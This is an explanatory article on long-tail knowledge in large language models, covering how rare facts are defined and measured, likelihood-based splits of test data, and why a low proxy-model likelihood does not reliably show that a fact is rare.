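# Long-tail knowledge in large language models: eliciting rare facts and recognising them

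## What is long-tail knowledge?

Long-tail knowledge consists of facts that rarely appear in written text, such as the founding year of a small town or the university where a little-known engineer took a doctorate. The name comes from a graph that ranks facts from most to least often stated and plots how many times each one occurs. The curve has a short, high head and a long, low tail. Researchers study whether large language models can state facts from the tail, and whether anyone can recognise those facts when a model states them. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) applies the term to rare entities, specialist expertise, languages with little written material and history that few people have digitised. It also reports that the field has no single agreed definition.

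### How a language model comes to hold facts

A language model is a program that computes probabilities for text. It works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common English word is usually one token, while an unusual surname may break into four or five. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. After "The poet Dante was born in", a good model puts most of the probability on "Florence". To generate text, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

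The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Because such products are tiny, researchers work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

log P(t₁ … tₙ) = log P(t₁) + log P(t₂ | t₁) + … + log P(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

This sum is the log-likelihood of the sentence. It is always negative, and a value nearer zero means more probable text.

Developers train a model on huge amounts of text, most of it from the web. One widely used collection, the Pile, holds 825 gigabytes. Each training step takes some passages and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. The model picks up facts through these adjustments, without anyone entering them one by one. Whatever it can state without a search engine or a supplied document comes from the weights, and researchers call this parametric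 knowledge. A closed-book question is one the model must answer from parametric knowledge alone.

This way of learning favours facts that occur often. As Badhe and colleagues explain, a fact's expected adjustment to the weights is proportional to its share of the training text. A fact that appears in only one document adjusts the weights once, and later adjustments may erase the effect. Even a single encyclopedia article is a tiny part of the training text. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, put their copy of the English Wikipedia at 3.6 billion tokens, about 0.09% of the number used to train the open model OLMo-2.

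### The frequency curve

Suppose a small library contains 1,000 different facts, and the rth most common fact appears 1,000 ÷ r times, rounded down. This is a simple version of Zipf's law, which describes how word counts fall with rank. *LongTail-Swap* (2025), a test of models on rare words, cites this law as the reason such words are hard to learn.

| Rank of the fact | Times it appears |
|---|---|
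| 1 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 500 |
| 10 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 |
| 501 to 1,000 | 1 each |

The library contains 7,069 mentions. The ten most common facts account for 2,927 of them, or 41%, and the 500 least common account for 7%. Training resembles picking a mention at random, which yields one of the top ten facts about two times in five, even though half of all the facts appear only once.

Real collections can be even steeper. *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) sorted the titles in the film database IMDb by number of user votes and divided the list into three parts, each with a third of the votes. The head contained 767 titles, the middle 4,113 and the tail 7,536,482. In DBpedia, a database of facts from Wikipedia, the tail contained 83% of entities (an entity is any particular person, place, work or organisation). The size of the tail also depended on the measure of popularity, and was smaller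 when the paper used the number of facts about an entity than when it used traffic.

### Four definitions of a rare fact

*In Search of the Long-Tail* (Li et al., 2023) lists four criteria in use for long-tail knowledge. They measure different things, so results under one should not be assumed to hold under another.

**Few relevant training documents.** *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counts the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For Dante's birthplace, these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. Software first has to identify the entities in every document, which took about three weeks for 2.1 terabytes of text. The count is rough. When the researchers read one such document for each of 300 questions, a third of the documents gave the answer to the question and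 another 27% contained something relevant. Counting documents that mention only the subject, or only the answer, works less well. Among questions with fewer than five documents mentioning both, neither of these counts still tracked whether models answered correctly.

This approach requires the training text, which many developers keep private. A public collection may serve as a substitute, since Kandpal and colleagues found that rankings of the same trivia questions from five collections were nearly the same, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97.

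Obscure web pages can state very common facts, so finding a fact on one does not show that the fact is rare. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) drew the questions in *Blind Men and the Elephant* from web pages that a standard quality filter discards. One question is about Mother Teresa's date of birth. The discarded pages give both August 26 and August 27, 1910, and the first date is in standard encyclopedias.

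**Low popularity of the entity.** *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen and colleagues, 2022) measures popularity by the subject's monthly Wikipedia page views, which are easy to obtain and can be used even for models whose training text is secret. *RPDR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a general definition in which a question is long-tail if the frequency f of its subject entity e does not exceed a threshold τ, or f(e) ≤ τ. Researchers choose τ. In the *RPDR* tests, the long-tail group has frequencies from 10 to 100, but the long-tail material generated for training includes anything below a million monthly page views.

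There are many ways to measure popularity. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), which describes a method for building test sets with controlled popularity, lists page views, incoming links, edits and page length. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) compares page views, mentions in Wikipedia text, and the number of verified facts that point to an entity. The correlations between these three measures range from 0.24 to 0.41, so an entity can easily be obscure on one measure and moderately popular on another.

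A deeper problem is that page views measure interest in an entity as a whole, not in a particular fact about it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports that as entities become more prominent, models get much better at naming them but only slightly better at saying when they were founded. One remedy is to count how often the subject occurs together with the relation, an approach that *Fine Tuning vs. Retrieval Augmented Generation for Less Popular Knowledge* (2024) attributes to the makers of the question set WiTQA.

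**Few entries in a knowledge base.** A knowledge base stores facts as triples, such as (Dante, place of birth, Florence). Cao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Open Knowledge Enrichment for Long-tail Entities*, call an entity long-tail if the base records only a few distinct properties for it, say five or fewer. Their example is the American voice actress Erika Harlacher, for whom the knowledge base Freebase had two. About 2.1 million Freebase entities had fewer than ten facts each, and 7,655 had more than a thousand. Cao and colleagues point out that some entities have few facts in the base only because volunteers have not yet added more, or because the entities became famous after the last update. Toroghi, Guo and Sanner (2025) still use this measure in *CoLoTa*, where they choose obscure entities by their small number of triples in Wikidata, the knowledge base linked to Wikipedia.

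**Low likelihood under a language model.** In *Benchmarking Long-tail Generalization with Likelihood Splits*, Godbole and Jia (2022) compute the log-likelihood of each sentence in a collection under GPT-2 and treat the lowest-scoring share as the tail. GPT-2 is a proxy model here, meaning that its likelihoods stand in for frequencies in real language, which nobody can observe directly. The method is general because it needs no named entity and no access to training text. Longer sentences score lower because they have more tokens, so Godbole and Jia also make a version that compares only sentences of similar length. They say that they test whether models can process unusual sentences, not whether models have memorised rare facts. Li and colleagues adopted the definition for statements of knowledge, which goes beyond what Godbole and Jia used it for.

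These definitions can give different results for the same sentence, such as "The city of Green Bay, Wisconsin, was incorporated in 1854." Green Bay has a famous football team, so its page views are high and its knowledge-base entry is long. The statement is therefore common under the second and third definitions. Under the first it is probably rare, at least compared with other writing about Green Bay, because match reports and weather forecasts do not give the year. The result under the fourth is harder to predict. The sentence has the same form as thousands of others about American towns, and 1854 is a plausible year for any of them, so a proxy model may well score it as ordinary. The model might give much the same score to the sentence with the year changed to 1856, which would make it false.

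A fact's rarity also depends on the body of statements it is compared with, called the reference distribution. Badhe and colleagues observe that a fact which hardly appears on the general web may be elementary in materials science or contract law. The head of the distribution is the common, high-probability part, and the tail is the rare, low-probability part. The reference distribution here is all written text unless a narrower field is named.

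### Recall and open generation

The literature often conflates two tasks, recall and open generation. In recall, a person asks for one particular rare fact. Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4 who wrote the 1996 book *Choke*. The answer is Stuart Woods, but GPT-4 named Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a better-known novel of the same name. In open generation, a person asks for rare facts and lets the model choose which ones to give. Li and colleagues did this within a fixed pattern, giving models a rule about allergies, ingredients and dishes and asking them to fill in its blanks with less frequent terms.

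The formula for log-likelihood shows why success at one task need not bring success at the other. Split a statement into its subject and the rest:

log P(statement) = log P(subject) + log P(rest | subject)

In recall, the question supplies the subject, so only the second term matters. For a well-learned fact, that term can be close to zero even if the subject is obscure. Open generation also depends on the first term. For example, one of Li and colleagues' statements is that an organisation with a branch in the Tarapacá Region, in northern Chile, has an office in South America. A hypothetical model could answer "South America" nine times in ten when asked about Tarapacá, but mention Tarapacá only once in 100,000 attempts when asked for examples of regions. Common settings for text generation make such mentions even rarer, because they discard the least probable tokens before picking one.

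An answer key is enough to catch a wrong answer to a recall question, but in open generation, a model asked for rare facts can fail by giving only familiar ones. A fact-check won't catch this failure because every item is true.

### Three conditions for a genuine tail generation

When a model is asked for rare facts, each statement it produces must meet three conditions to count as a success.

1. It is rare in the reference distribution.
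2. It is true.
3. The model knows it and did not guess, which is to say that its weights hold this particular fact and not just a pattern that happens to yield the right words.

A claim can be rare without being true. A newly invented claim appears in no document, so it is as rare as possible by the first definition. Careless wording can also make a claim inaccurate. Li and colleagues give, as a long-tail example, the inference that a person with hepatitis should take sofosbuvir. The drug treats only hepatitis C, so the statement holds for only some people with hepatitis. It is also debatable whether hepatitis counts as long-tail, because Li and colleagues' matching common example is asthma, and being less likely than asthma is a weak form of rarity.

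Tests most often skip the third condition. Mallen and colleagues noticed that models can answer some kinds of question correctly without having memorised the fact, for example by inferring a nationality from a name or by answering "red" when asked for a colour. The Tarapacá statement has the same weakness, since the name sounds Spanish and "South America" is a fair guess. Yes-or-no questions are even easier to guess. When Toroghi and colleagues replaced the famous entities in such questions with obscure ones, the accuracy of OpenAI's model o1 fell from 88% to 67%, yet the model still answered 97% of the time. If a share k of a model's answers comes from knowledge and the rest are coin tosses, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2, so an accuracy of 67% corresponds to a k of only 34%. Real guesses are better informed than coin tosses, and these questions require reasoning as well as facts, so the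 figure only illustrates how far accuracy can exceed the share of facts known.

### Why it matters for evaluation

People judge models by their scores on test sets, most of which cover widely documented facts. Kandpal and colleagues found that most questions in TriviaQA, a standard trivia set, are about facts with between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents in the training text. Mallen and colleagues found that famous subjects dominate another standard set, Natural Questions, so they built their own, PopQA. Badhe and colleagues make the same criticism of the broad tests that developers cite when they release a model, since these draw on human exams and Wikipedia trivia.

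Writing new questions does not necessarily fix this. Li and colleagues argue that human writers tend to think of familiar examples first, and that training models on the most likely next token gives them the same tendency. A developer who asks a model for a thousand test questions may therefore get only questions about common facts. Other models will do well on these, but their scores will be little evidence of how well they know rare facts. To check for this problem, the developer needs a way to measure how common the facts in the questions are.

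## How does a model's likelihood sort statements into common and rare?

A developer can check how common a set of facts is by ranking them by the probability a proxy model assigns to each. The ranking takes little compute, but it depends strongly on the length of each statement, so much of the effort in published methods goes into controlling for length.

### Scoring a finished statement

To score a statement, the software gives the proxy model the finished text and records the probability of each token given the ones before it, without generating any new tokens. For "The poet Dante was born in Florence", it records the probability of "poet" after "The", of "Dante" after "The poet", and so on. The sum of the natural logarithms of these probabilities is the total log-likelihood, written L(x) for a statement x with tokens t₁ … tₙ. A gap of 1 between two totals means that one statement is about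 2.7 times as probable as the other, and a gap of 5 means about 150 times.

Sometimes the useful quantity is the probability of a text given another text c, such as a question given the passage it is about. The software then feeds in c first and counts only the tokens that follow it:

L(x | c) = log P(t₁ | c) + log P(t₂ | c, t₁) + … + log P(tₙ | c, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

*Perplexity*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software Inspect, describes one scorer for whole texts and another for a text that follows a context. Both need the log-probabilities of tokens in the input, which Inspect can get only from vLLM and Amazon's SageMaker. vLLM is a program for running models whose weights anyone can download, so in practice the proxy is often an open model rather than the strongest one on the market.

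### How length distorts the score

Since longer statements tend to have lower totals, the obvious correction is to divide by the number of tokens:

mean log-likelihood = L(x) / n

Many papers report the same quantity as perplexity, which is exp(−L(x) / n). A lower perplexity means more probable text.

Dividing by length introduces its own distortion. Suppose "Green Bay was incorporated in 1854" has 8 tokens and a total log-probability of −24, which is a mean of −3. Inserting "a city in the state of Wisconsin" after the name adds 9 tokens, including the commas. Most of them are easy to predict, so the total falls by only 10, to −34, and the mean rises to −2. The longer sentence is about 22,000 times less probable than the short one, but its mean ranks it as more ordinary, even though both state the same fact about Green Bay's incorporation.

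In *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) encountered the second distortion while using perplexity to choose wordings for Chinese text classification. A short, sensible message had a perplexity of 17.21. Adding a long string of nonsense in front of it lowered the perplexity to 5.85, which implied that the nonsense version was more natural. The example probably exaggerates the effect, because the nonsense repeats a phrase almost word for word and their model predicts each token from the text on both sides, so each copy helps to predict the other. But they also compared whole data sets and found lower average perplexity where texts were longer. For their first experiments, they gave up on correcting the score and kept only sentences of 14 or 15 words.

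Per-token scores also depend on how a model splits text into tokens. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization*, a note by an open-source AI research group on ranking possible answers, points out that two models could give each text the same log-likelihood and still have different per-token scores because one uses more tokens. To correct for length, the group's testing software therefore divides by the number of bytes, the units in which computers store characters. This removes the dependence on the tokeniser, but easily predicted extra words still pull the average towards zero.

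Writers use "likelihood" for different scores. In *Likelihood*, a documentation page from the AI company Cohere, it means the mean log-likelihood per token, typically a number between −15 and 0. Godbole and Jia instead use the total log-likelihood.

### Likelihood Splits

Godbole and Jia introduced likelihood scoring as a way to build harder tests from existing data. Researchers usually divide a data set into training and test examples at random, so the two sets are similar and a model can do well without handling anything unusual. Godbole and Jia instead divided three data sets by likelihood. SPIDER contains 8,034 English questions, each with a matching SQL database query. SNLI contains about 569,000 pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. BoolQ contains 12,697 yes-or-no questions, each with a passage to read.

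They scored each example by its total log-likelihood under GPT-2, put a chosen fraction p with the lowest scores into the evaluation set, and trained on the rest. For SPIDER, the score is the likelihood of the whole question. For BoolQ, it is the likelihood of the question given the passage, and for SNLI, the likelihood of the second sentence given the first and the correct label. An SNLI sentence can therefore score low because it is an unusual match for the first sentence, even if it would be ordinary by itself.

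Godbole and Jia used GPT-2 in two ways. In the first, they left the model unchanged and put a short prompt before the text, such as "write a database question:". In the second, they fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, on the data set in question, so that its scores reflected what is usual for that kind of text. Because a model gives higher probabilities to text it has trained on, they split the data into three parts, called folds, trained a copy of GPT-2 on two of them and scored the third with it, repeating this until every example had a score.

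To control for length, they grouped the examples by number of words and took the lowest-scoring share p from each group. A short question then counts as rare only if its score is low for a short question. They rejected perplexity for this purpose because it overcorrected and filled the evaluation set with short examples. This is the same distortion that Lu and colleagues encountered, because averages that make long texts look too common also leave too many short texts in the tail.

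In SPIDER, they also swapped examples between the training and evaluation sets until every basic element of the evaluation queries appeared at least once in training, so that no model had to produce a function name it had never seen. In SNLI and BoolQ, they split the examples for each correct answer separately, which kept the answers balanced.

### What the splits did to error rates

Godbole and Jia then trained several models on each division and compared their errors with those on random splits. The table gives the error rates behind their three headline figures, all from the version that used a fine-tuned GPT-2. The percentages in brackets are increases relative to the random split.

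| Data set and model tested | Random split | Likelihood Split | Likelihood Split with length control |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIDER, T5-base | 21.4% | 34.0% (+59%) | 28.7% (+34%) |
| SNLI, ELECTRA-large | 9.0% | 17.4% (+93%) | 18.4% (+104%) |
| BoolQ, RoBERTa-large | 15.6% | 20.7% (+33%) | 21.1% (+35%) |

In percentage points, SPIDER lost the most accuracy (12.6, against 8.4 for SNLI and 5.1 for BoolQ). SNLI had the largest relative increase in error rate, partly because its error rate started so low. The BoolQ result also varies by model. For ELECTRA-large, the same split raised the error rate by only 20%.

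Length control removed a good part of the effect on SPIDER, where longer questions are harder to translate into queries. The reduction was even larger when GPT-2 was prompted instead of fine-tuned, because fine-tuning had already weakened the link between length and likelihood on SPIDER. With the prompted GPT-2, T5-base lost 18 points of accuracy without length control and 5.1 points with it, so most of the apparent difficulty of rare questions was due to their length. On SNLI and BoolQ, length control made the test slightly harder for the models in the table, so length cannot explain the drop there.

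When length is controlled for, the score depends more on vocabulary. The length-controlled evaluation sets for SPIDER contain shorter questions with a larger share of rare words, which Godbole and Jia define as those occurring at most once per million words in a standard frequency list. On SNLI, they found that some of RoBERTa-large's errors came from missing world knowledge, such as what crowd-surfing is or that Lincoln Logs are a toy. Those examples are close to long-tail knowledge, but others in the same sets contain misspellings or doubtful labels.

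Godbole and Jia also reversed the splits, training on the unlikely examples and testing on the likely ones, to see whether any systematic difference between training and test data would hurt the models. ELECTRA-large reached 96.7% on SNLI, compared with 91.0% on random splits, and T5-base reached 83.9% on SPIDER, compared with 78.6%. The BoolQ results stayed close to those on random splits. The direction of the split therefore matters, but the reversal does not separate rare examples from examples that are hard for some other reason. Human accuracy on SNLI also fell, from 88.7% on random splits to 83.6% on the Likelihood Split, which suggests that some of the unlikely examples are hard for reasons other than rarity.

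The method might also just pick out GPT-2's own weak points, in which case GPT-2 should do unusually badly on the resulting test. The medium-sized GPT-2 was 9.3 points less accurate than T5-base on random splits of SPIDER. The gap was 8.8 points on the Likelihood Split that GPT-2 had helped to create, so the split did not put it at a particular disadvantage. Godbole and Jia also repeated the scoring with the large GPT-2. Its fine-tuned scores had a correlation of 0.96 with those of the medium model, but the two SPIDER evaluation sets still differed in 16% of their examples, since two proxies can agree well on the overall order and still disagree about many examples near the dividing line.

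### From existing sentences to generated statements

Likelihood Splits start from an existing collection, but in *In Search of the Long-Tail*, Li and colleagues used the same kind of score to check statements that models had generated. For each of their rules, they tested whether the set of statements meant to be rare was less likely than the set meant to be common. They used InstructGPT (text-davinci-003) as a proxy, which they describe as the largest model then available that provided log-probabilities.

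Their measure is the difference between two averages:

δ = mean(D(H)) − mean(D(L))

H is the set of statements meant to be common, L is the set meant to be rare, and D is the log-likelihood under the proxy model. The head–tail gap, δ, measures how much more likely H is than L on average. If δ is clearly positive, the rare set is less likely, as intended. If it is near zero, the two sets are indistinguishable on average, and if it is negative, the statements meant to be rare are more likely. Li and colleagues treat a δ above 0.3 as a decent separation, a threshold they call empirical and do not derive. They apply δ both to models that they simply asked for less frequent terms and to their own guided search.

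The comparison only makes sense among statements of similar length and format, a condition that is part of their definition of the tail. A little algebra shows why. The total log-likelihood of a statement built from a template has two parts, F from the fixed words of the template and V from the terms that fill its blanks. So, on totals,

δ = [mean F(H) − mean F(L)] + [mean V(H) − mean V(L)]

If both sets use one template, the first bracket is close to zero, and δ mainly reflects how common the filled-in terms are. If the common statements come from a short, plain template and the rare ones from a long, awkward one, the first bracket may be large, and δ will be positive even if both sets are about the same places. Using one template therefore controls for length, much as Godbole and Jia's grouping by length does, and also for sentence structure. This control is rough, because one name may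 have more tokens than another and because the probability of a fixed word depends on the terms before it.

The formula does not require InstructGPT. For six of their rules, Li and colleagues also scored the statements from their search with three open Llama models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Sets that were unlikely under InstructGPT were also unlikely under these models. This agreement gives some support to the choice of proxy, although six rules are a small sample and language models train on much the same web text.

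### A worked example

The template "A company with a branch in the ___ Region has an office in ___ America" can be filled with "Great Lakes" and "North", or with "Tarapacá" and "South". All the numbers in this example are invented. The example assumes that the proxy model splits "Tarapacá" into four tokens and that the 13 tokens in the first row have the same probabilities in both statements. Each of the other entries gives a token's probability, with its logarithm in brackets.

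| Part of the statement | Great Lakes | Tarapacá |
|---|---|---|
| 13 shared tokens, including the full stop | (−28.8) | (−28.8) |
| Name | Great 0.002 (−6.2), Lakes 0.5 (−0.7) | Tar 0.00002 (−10.8), ap 0.1 (−2.3), ac 0.8 (−0.2), á 0.9 (−0.1) |
| "Region" | 0.1 (−2.3) | 0.4 (−0.9) |
| "North" or "South" | 0.4 (−0.9) | 0.3 (−1.2) |
| **Total** | **−38.9** | **−44.3** |
| Number of tokens | 17 | 19 |
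| **Mean per token** | **−2.29** | **−2.33** |

Almost all of the difference comes from one token, the first piece of "Tarapacá". The word "Region" slightly reduces the difference, since it is easier to predict after an obscure Chilean name than after "Great Lakes". Small effects like this keep the first bracket in the formula from being exactly zero.

If each set contains only this one statement, δ on totals is 5.4, which makes the Tarapacá statement about 220 times less probable. On per-token means, δ is only 0.04, far below the mark of 0.3, because the last two tokens of "Tarapacá" are nearly certain given the first two and so raise the mean. Dividing by bytes would give −0.48 and −0.56. This gap of 0.08 is proportionally larger because splitting a name into more tokens does not change its byte count.

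The value of δ is hard to interpret without knowing which score was used. If the scores are totals, a δ of 0.3 means that the typical common statement is only 1.35 times as probable as the typical rare one, which is a very small difference. If they are per-token means, a gap of 0.3 at the lengths in the table means that the Tarapacá statement is about 30,000 times less probable than the other.

Li and colleagues define D as log-likelihood but do not state whether they divide it by length. The instructions that accompany the code for *In Search of the Long-Tail* do not make this clear either. Their plot of δ has an axis from −1.5 to 2, which suggests but does not confirm that they divide by length, because swapping a single famous name for an obscure one can easily change a total by 5 or more. Anyone applying the 0.3 mark to new data should first compute δ with and without this division.

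### Sets and single statements

Because δ compares averages, it can be large even when most of the supposedly rare statements are ordinary. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five common statements each have a total of −40. In one experiment, the five statements meant to be rare each have a total of −45. In another, four have a total of −40 and the fifth has −65. Both experiments give a δ of 5, but in the second, a "rare" statement picked at random has a four in five chance of being ordinary.

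The spread of the scores matters as well. If the scores in both sets follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the chance that a randomly chosen rare statement scores below a randomly chosen common one is Φ(δ / (σ√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a δ of 0.3, this chance is 98% if σ is 0.1, but only 58% if σ is 1. A δ of 0 would give 50%. For some rules, Li and colleagues plot the full distributions next to δ, and these plots show an overlap between the two sets that δ does not measure.

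A researcher needs a cut-off to judge whether a single statement is rare. For the template above, the researcher could fill the blank with several hundred regions from a gazetteer, score the resulting true statements, and set the cut-off at the value below which the lowest tenth fall. A new statement from the template would count as rare if it scored below the cut-off. The researcher could then report what share of a model's "rare" statements really are rare, and discard the others. The cut-off would be valid only for that template and proxy model, since changing either shifts all the scores.

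Li and colleagues write that the exact border between head and tail is hard to define, so they define the tail only by comparison. Godbole and Jia need a border because every example has to go into either the head or the tail, and they place it by choosing the size of the evaluation set. The sizes of their sets imply that the tail is the least likely 3.5% of SNLI, about 26% of SPIDER and 40% of BoolQ. A question in the least likely 40% of its data set may not be rare in the ordinary sense.

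## Does a low likelihood show that a fact is rare?

A low likelihood means that the proxy model assigns little probability to a particular string of words. The words may state a rare fact, but the statement may also be false, clumsy, or unusually worded.

A framework from linguistics helps to separate these causes. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, start from a writer who has a message m in mind and expresses it either grammatically (g = 1) or with an error (g = 0). The probability of a string s is then a sum over everything the writer might have meant:

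P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m)

For a grammatical sentence, the largest term by far is usually the probability of the message itself. Hu and colleagues count the choice of wording as part of the message, so anyone studying facts has to split it once more:

log P(sentence) ≈ log P(claim) + log P(wording | claim)

A proxy model gives only the sum of these two terms. The first is the chance that a writer makes this claim in any words, and only this term measures rarity. The second is the chance that a writer who makes the claim words it in exactly this way.

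### What else lowers the score

Falsehood lowers the first term, since writers assert most false claims less often than true ones. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2020), in *Misinformation Has High Perplexity*, tried to detect false claims about COVID-19 by their high perplexity, after further training GPT-2 on evidence relevant to the claims. After "5G communication transmits", a model trained this way gave "information" a probability of 0.7 and "COVID-19" a probability of 0.0002. Their example true claims had perplexities of about 6 to 8, and their false ones 146 to 556. However, the evidence included close paraphrases of some true claims, so those claims had also become common in the model's training data. A perplexity threshold correctly classified 75.4% of the full set of 142 scientific claims, compared with 71% for calling every claim false.

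In *Towards Few-Shot Fact-Checking via Perplexity*, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2021) placed the evidence in front of each claim instead of training on it. On 6,666 claims from the fact-checking set FEVER, half of them supported by evidence, the best threshold classified 67% correctly. Falsehood therefore affects the likelihood, but only weakly. The effect can still be large enough to be mistaken for rarity. Under GPT-2, "Washing hands prevents the spread of diseases" had a perplexity of 96.74, and the same sentence with "helps" in place of "prevents" had 201.10. The difference in mean log-likelihood is 0.73, more than twice Li and colleagues' threshold of 0.3. One pair of sentences proves little, but it shows how a set of familiar statements with one wrong word in each could produce a sizeable head–tail gap.

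Models sometimes even assign a higher probability to an impossible statement than to a possible one. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) compared "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake" with the same sentence ending in "explorer", which is unlikely but possible. Under some conditions, all the models they tested did worse than chance at giving the possible sentence the higher probability. "Brake" tends to appear near "car", and this association can outweigh the fact that a brake cannot issue a ticket.

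Awkward wording lowers the second term. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, took 50 ordinary sentences and made four variants of each. In one sentence, John craves a glass of cold water. In the variants, he craves cold beer (less frequent), "water cold" (ungrammatical), cold tears (odd in context) or cold laptops (nonsensical). Across eight models, the nonsensical variants lost the most probability, and the odd-in-context variants lost about as much as the ungrammatical ones. A researcher therefore cannot tell from a low probability alone whether a sentence is ungrammatical or odd in some other way.

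Unlike Leivada and colleagues, Hu and colleagues think that likelihoods can reveal what a model has learned of grammar, provided that one compares two sentences with nearly the same message. But they agree that unpaired sentences are hard to sort. In tests on 280,000 English and Chinese sentence pairs, they found poor separation between grammatical and ungrammatical strings, as they had predicted. For example, GPT-2 gives the correct "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the incorrect "The moon emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons.

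Unusual vocabulary greatly lowers a sentence's likelihood, and the clearest measurements come from sentences that state no known fact. White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, generated pairs of correct and incorrect sentences for 67 grammatical patterns, with 1,000 pairs per pattern at each of three levels of word frequency. A typical sentence from the middle level is "All fitters are lauded by most laymen." At the lowest level, the target words occur at most about once in six million words. From the highest frequency level to the lowest, the log-likelihood per word of the correct sentences fell by 2.58 on average, and by at least 2.20 in every base model (a model trained only to predict text). For a seven-word sentence, the average drop lowers the total log-likelihood by about 18. The sentence about fitters would rank very low in any likelihood ranking, even though it expresses no long-tail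 knowledge.

The same study shows that a low score can be a poor guide to a model's ability. Rare words made both sentences in a pair less probable but mostly did not change which one scored higher. Between the highest and lowest frequency levels, the share of pairs in which the correct sentence scored higher fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

Tokenizers also tend to split rare words into more tokens. White and Arase mention this difference from common words, but their experiment does not separate its effect from that of frequency. A name's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so splitting does not in itself lower it, but errors in those probabilities multiply too. If a model underestimates each of five tokens by a fifth, the name gets about a third of the probability it should have, while a one-token name with the same error would get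 four fifths.

### Competition among wordings

A fact that can be expressed in many ways may have a low likelihood in any one wording, because the claim's probability is divided among all of them. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem for multiple-choice tests. One question asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the correct option is "Whirlpool bath". A model may put most of its probability on "Bathtub", which is equally correct but not an option. "Whirlpool bath" can then receive less probability than a wrong option such as "Puddle".

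If writers state two facts equally often, but always use the same sentence for the first and choose evenly among 20 sentences for the second, each of those 20 has a log-likelihood 3.0 lower (the natural logarithm of 20) than the sentence for the first fact. One remedy is to add up the probabilities of several paraphrases of each statement. The sum is still too low, since no list of paraphrases is complete, but it depends less on any single wording.

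Holtzman and colleagues' own remedy is to divide the probability of an answer after the question by its probability after a neutral phrase, such as "the answer is:". This corrects for answers that are improbable in any context. With the largest GPT-3 model, it raised accuracy on the science test OpenBookQA from 33.2% to 58.0%. But on HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the best continuation of a passage, it scored 53.5%, while the average log-likelihood per token scored 77.2%.

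Competition sometimes cannot change a ranking. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures competition as the probability that goes to synonyms of the answer options. It notes that if the probability on all unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the two best options, redistributing it could not reverse their order. The same reasoning applies to two statements of fact, but the condition is hard to meet because almost all the probability after an open prompt lies on unlisted strings.

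### Naming the entities and linking them

Even a true statement in plain words can score low for two different reasons. Writers may seldom mention the entities, or they may mention them often but seldom together. For a subject s and an attribute o in a fixed template, the log-likelihood splits accordingly, leaving aside the words of the template:

log P(s, o) = [log P(s) + log P(o)] + log [P(o | s) / P(o)]

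The first bracket is the naming part, which reflects how likely the two entities are to be mentioned at all. The last term is the link part, which statisticians call pointwise mutual information. It is positive if the subject makes the attribute more probable, zero if the subject makes no difference, and negative if it makes the attribute less probable.

One can measure P(o) by scoring the attribute after a neutral subject such as "This person". Holtzman and colleagues chose neutral phrases from the same kind of text because their estimates of an answer's probability without context "vary wildly". *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) uses a similar subtraction to compare how different models respond to prompts.

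The table below applies the split to four true statements of the form "___ once lived in Vienna". Mark Twain spent part of the late 1890s there. Adalbert Stifter was a nineteenth-century Austrian novelist, and Nikolai Trubetzkoy was a Russian linguist whom textbooks associate with Prague. The numbers are invented, on the assumption that "Vienna" has a probability of 1% after a neutral subject, 50% after Freud or Stifter, and a third of 1% after Twain or Trubetzkoy.

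| | Predictable link (+3.9) | Surprising link (−1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Famous name (naming part −13.6)** | Sigmund Freud: −9.7 | Mark Twain: −14.7 |
| **Obscure name (naming part −18.6)** | Adalbert Stifter: −14.7 | Nikolai Trubetzkoy: −19.7 |

The statements about Twain and Stifter have the same total, so they rank as equally rare by likelihood, but they are rare in different senses. A reader who had never heard of Stifter could guess that an Austrian novelist lived in Vienna, but few readers would guess where Twain was living in 1898. Ranking by page views is also unsatisfactory for someone who wants little-known facts, because it would put Stifter in the tail and Twain in the head.

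Li and colleagues' Tarapacá statement belongs in the same cell as Stifter, because the name is obscure but the continent is easy to guess. A large head–tail gap may therefore mean only that a method has found obscure names. Reporting the two parts separately would show this.

False statements can also have a negative link part. "Mark Twain once lived in Oslo" would have one, and as far as anyone knows it is false. Likelihood alone therefore cannot distinguish surprising truths about famous entities from invented claims.

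### A proxy that has learned the fact

The link part also depends on what the proxy has learned. A model that has learned a biography of Twain may give "Vienna" a high probability after his name, which makes the statement look common even if few people have written it. Better proxies can make this worse, because as models store more rare facts, they give the answers higher probabilities even though the facts are still as rare.

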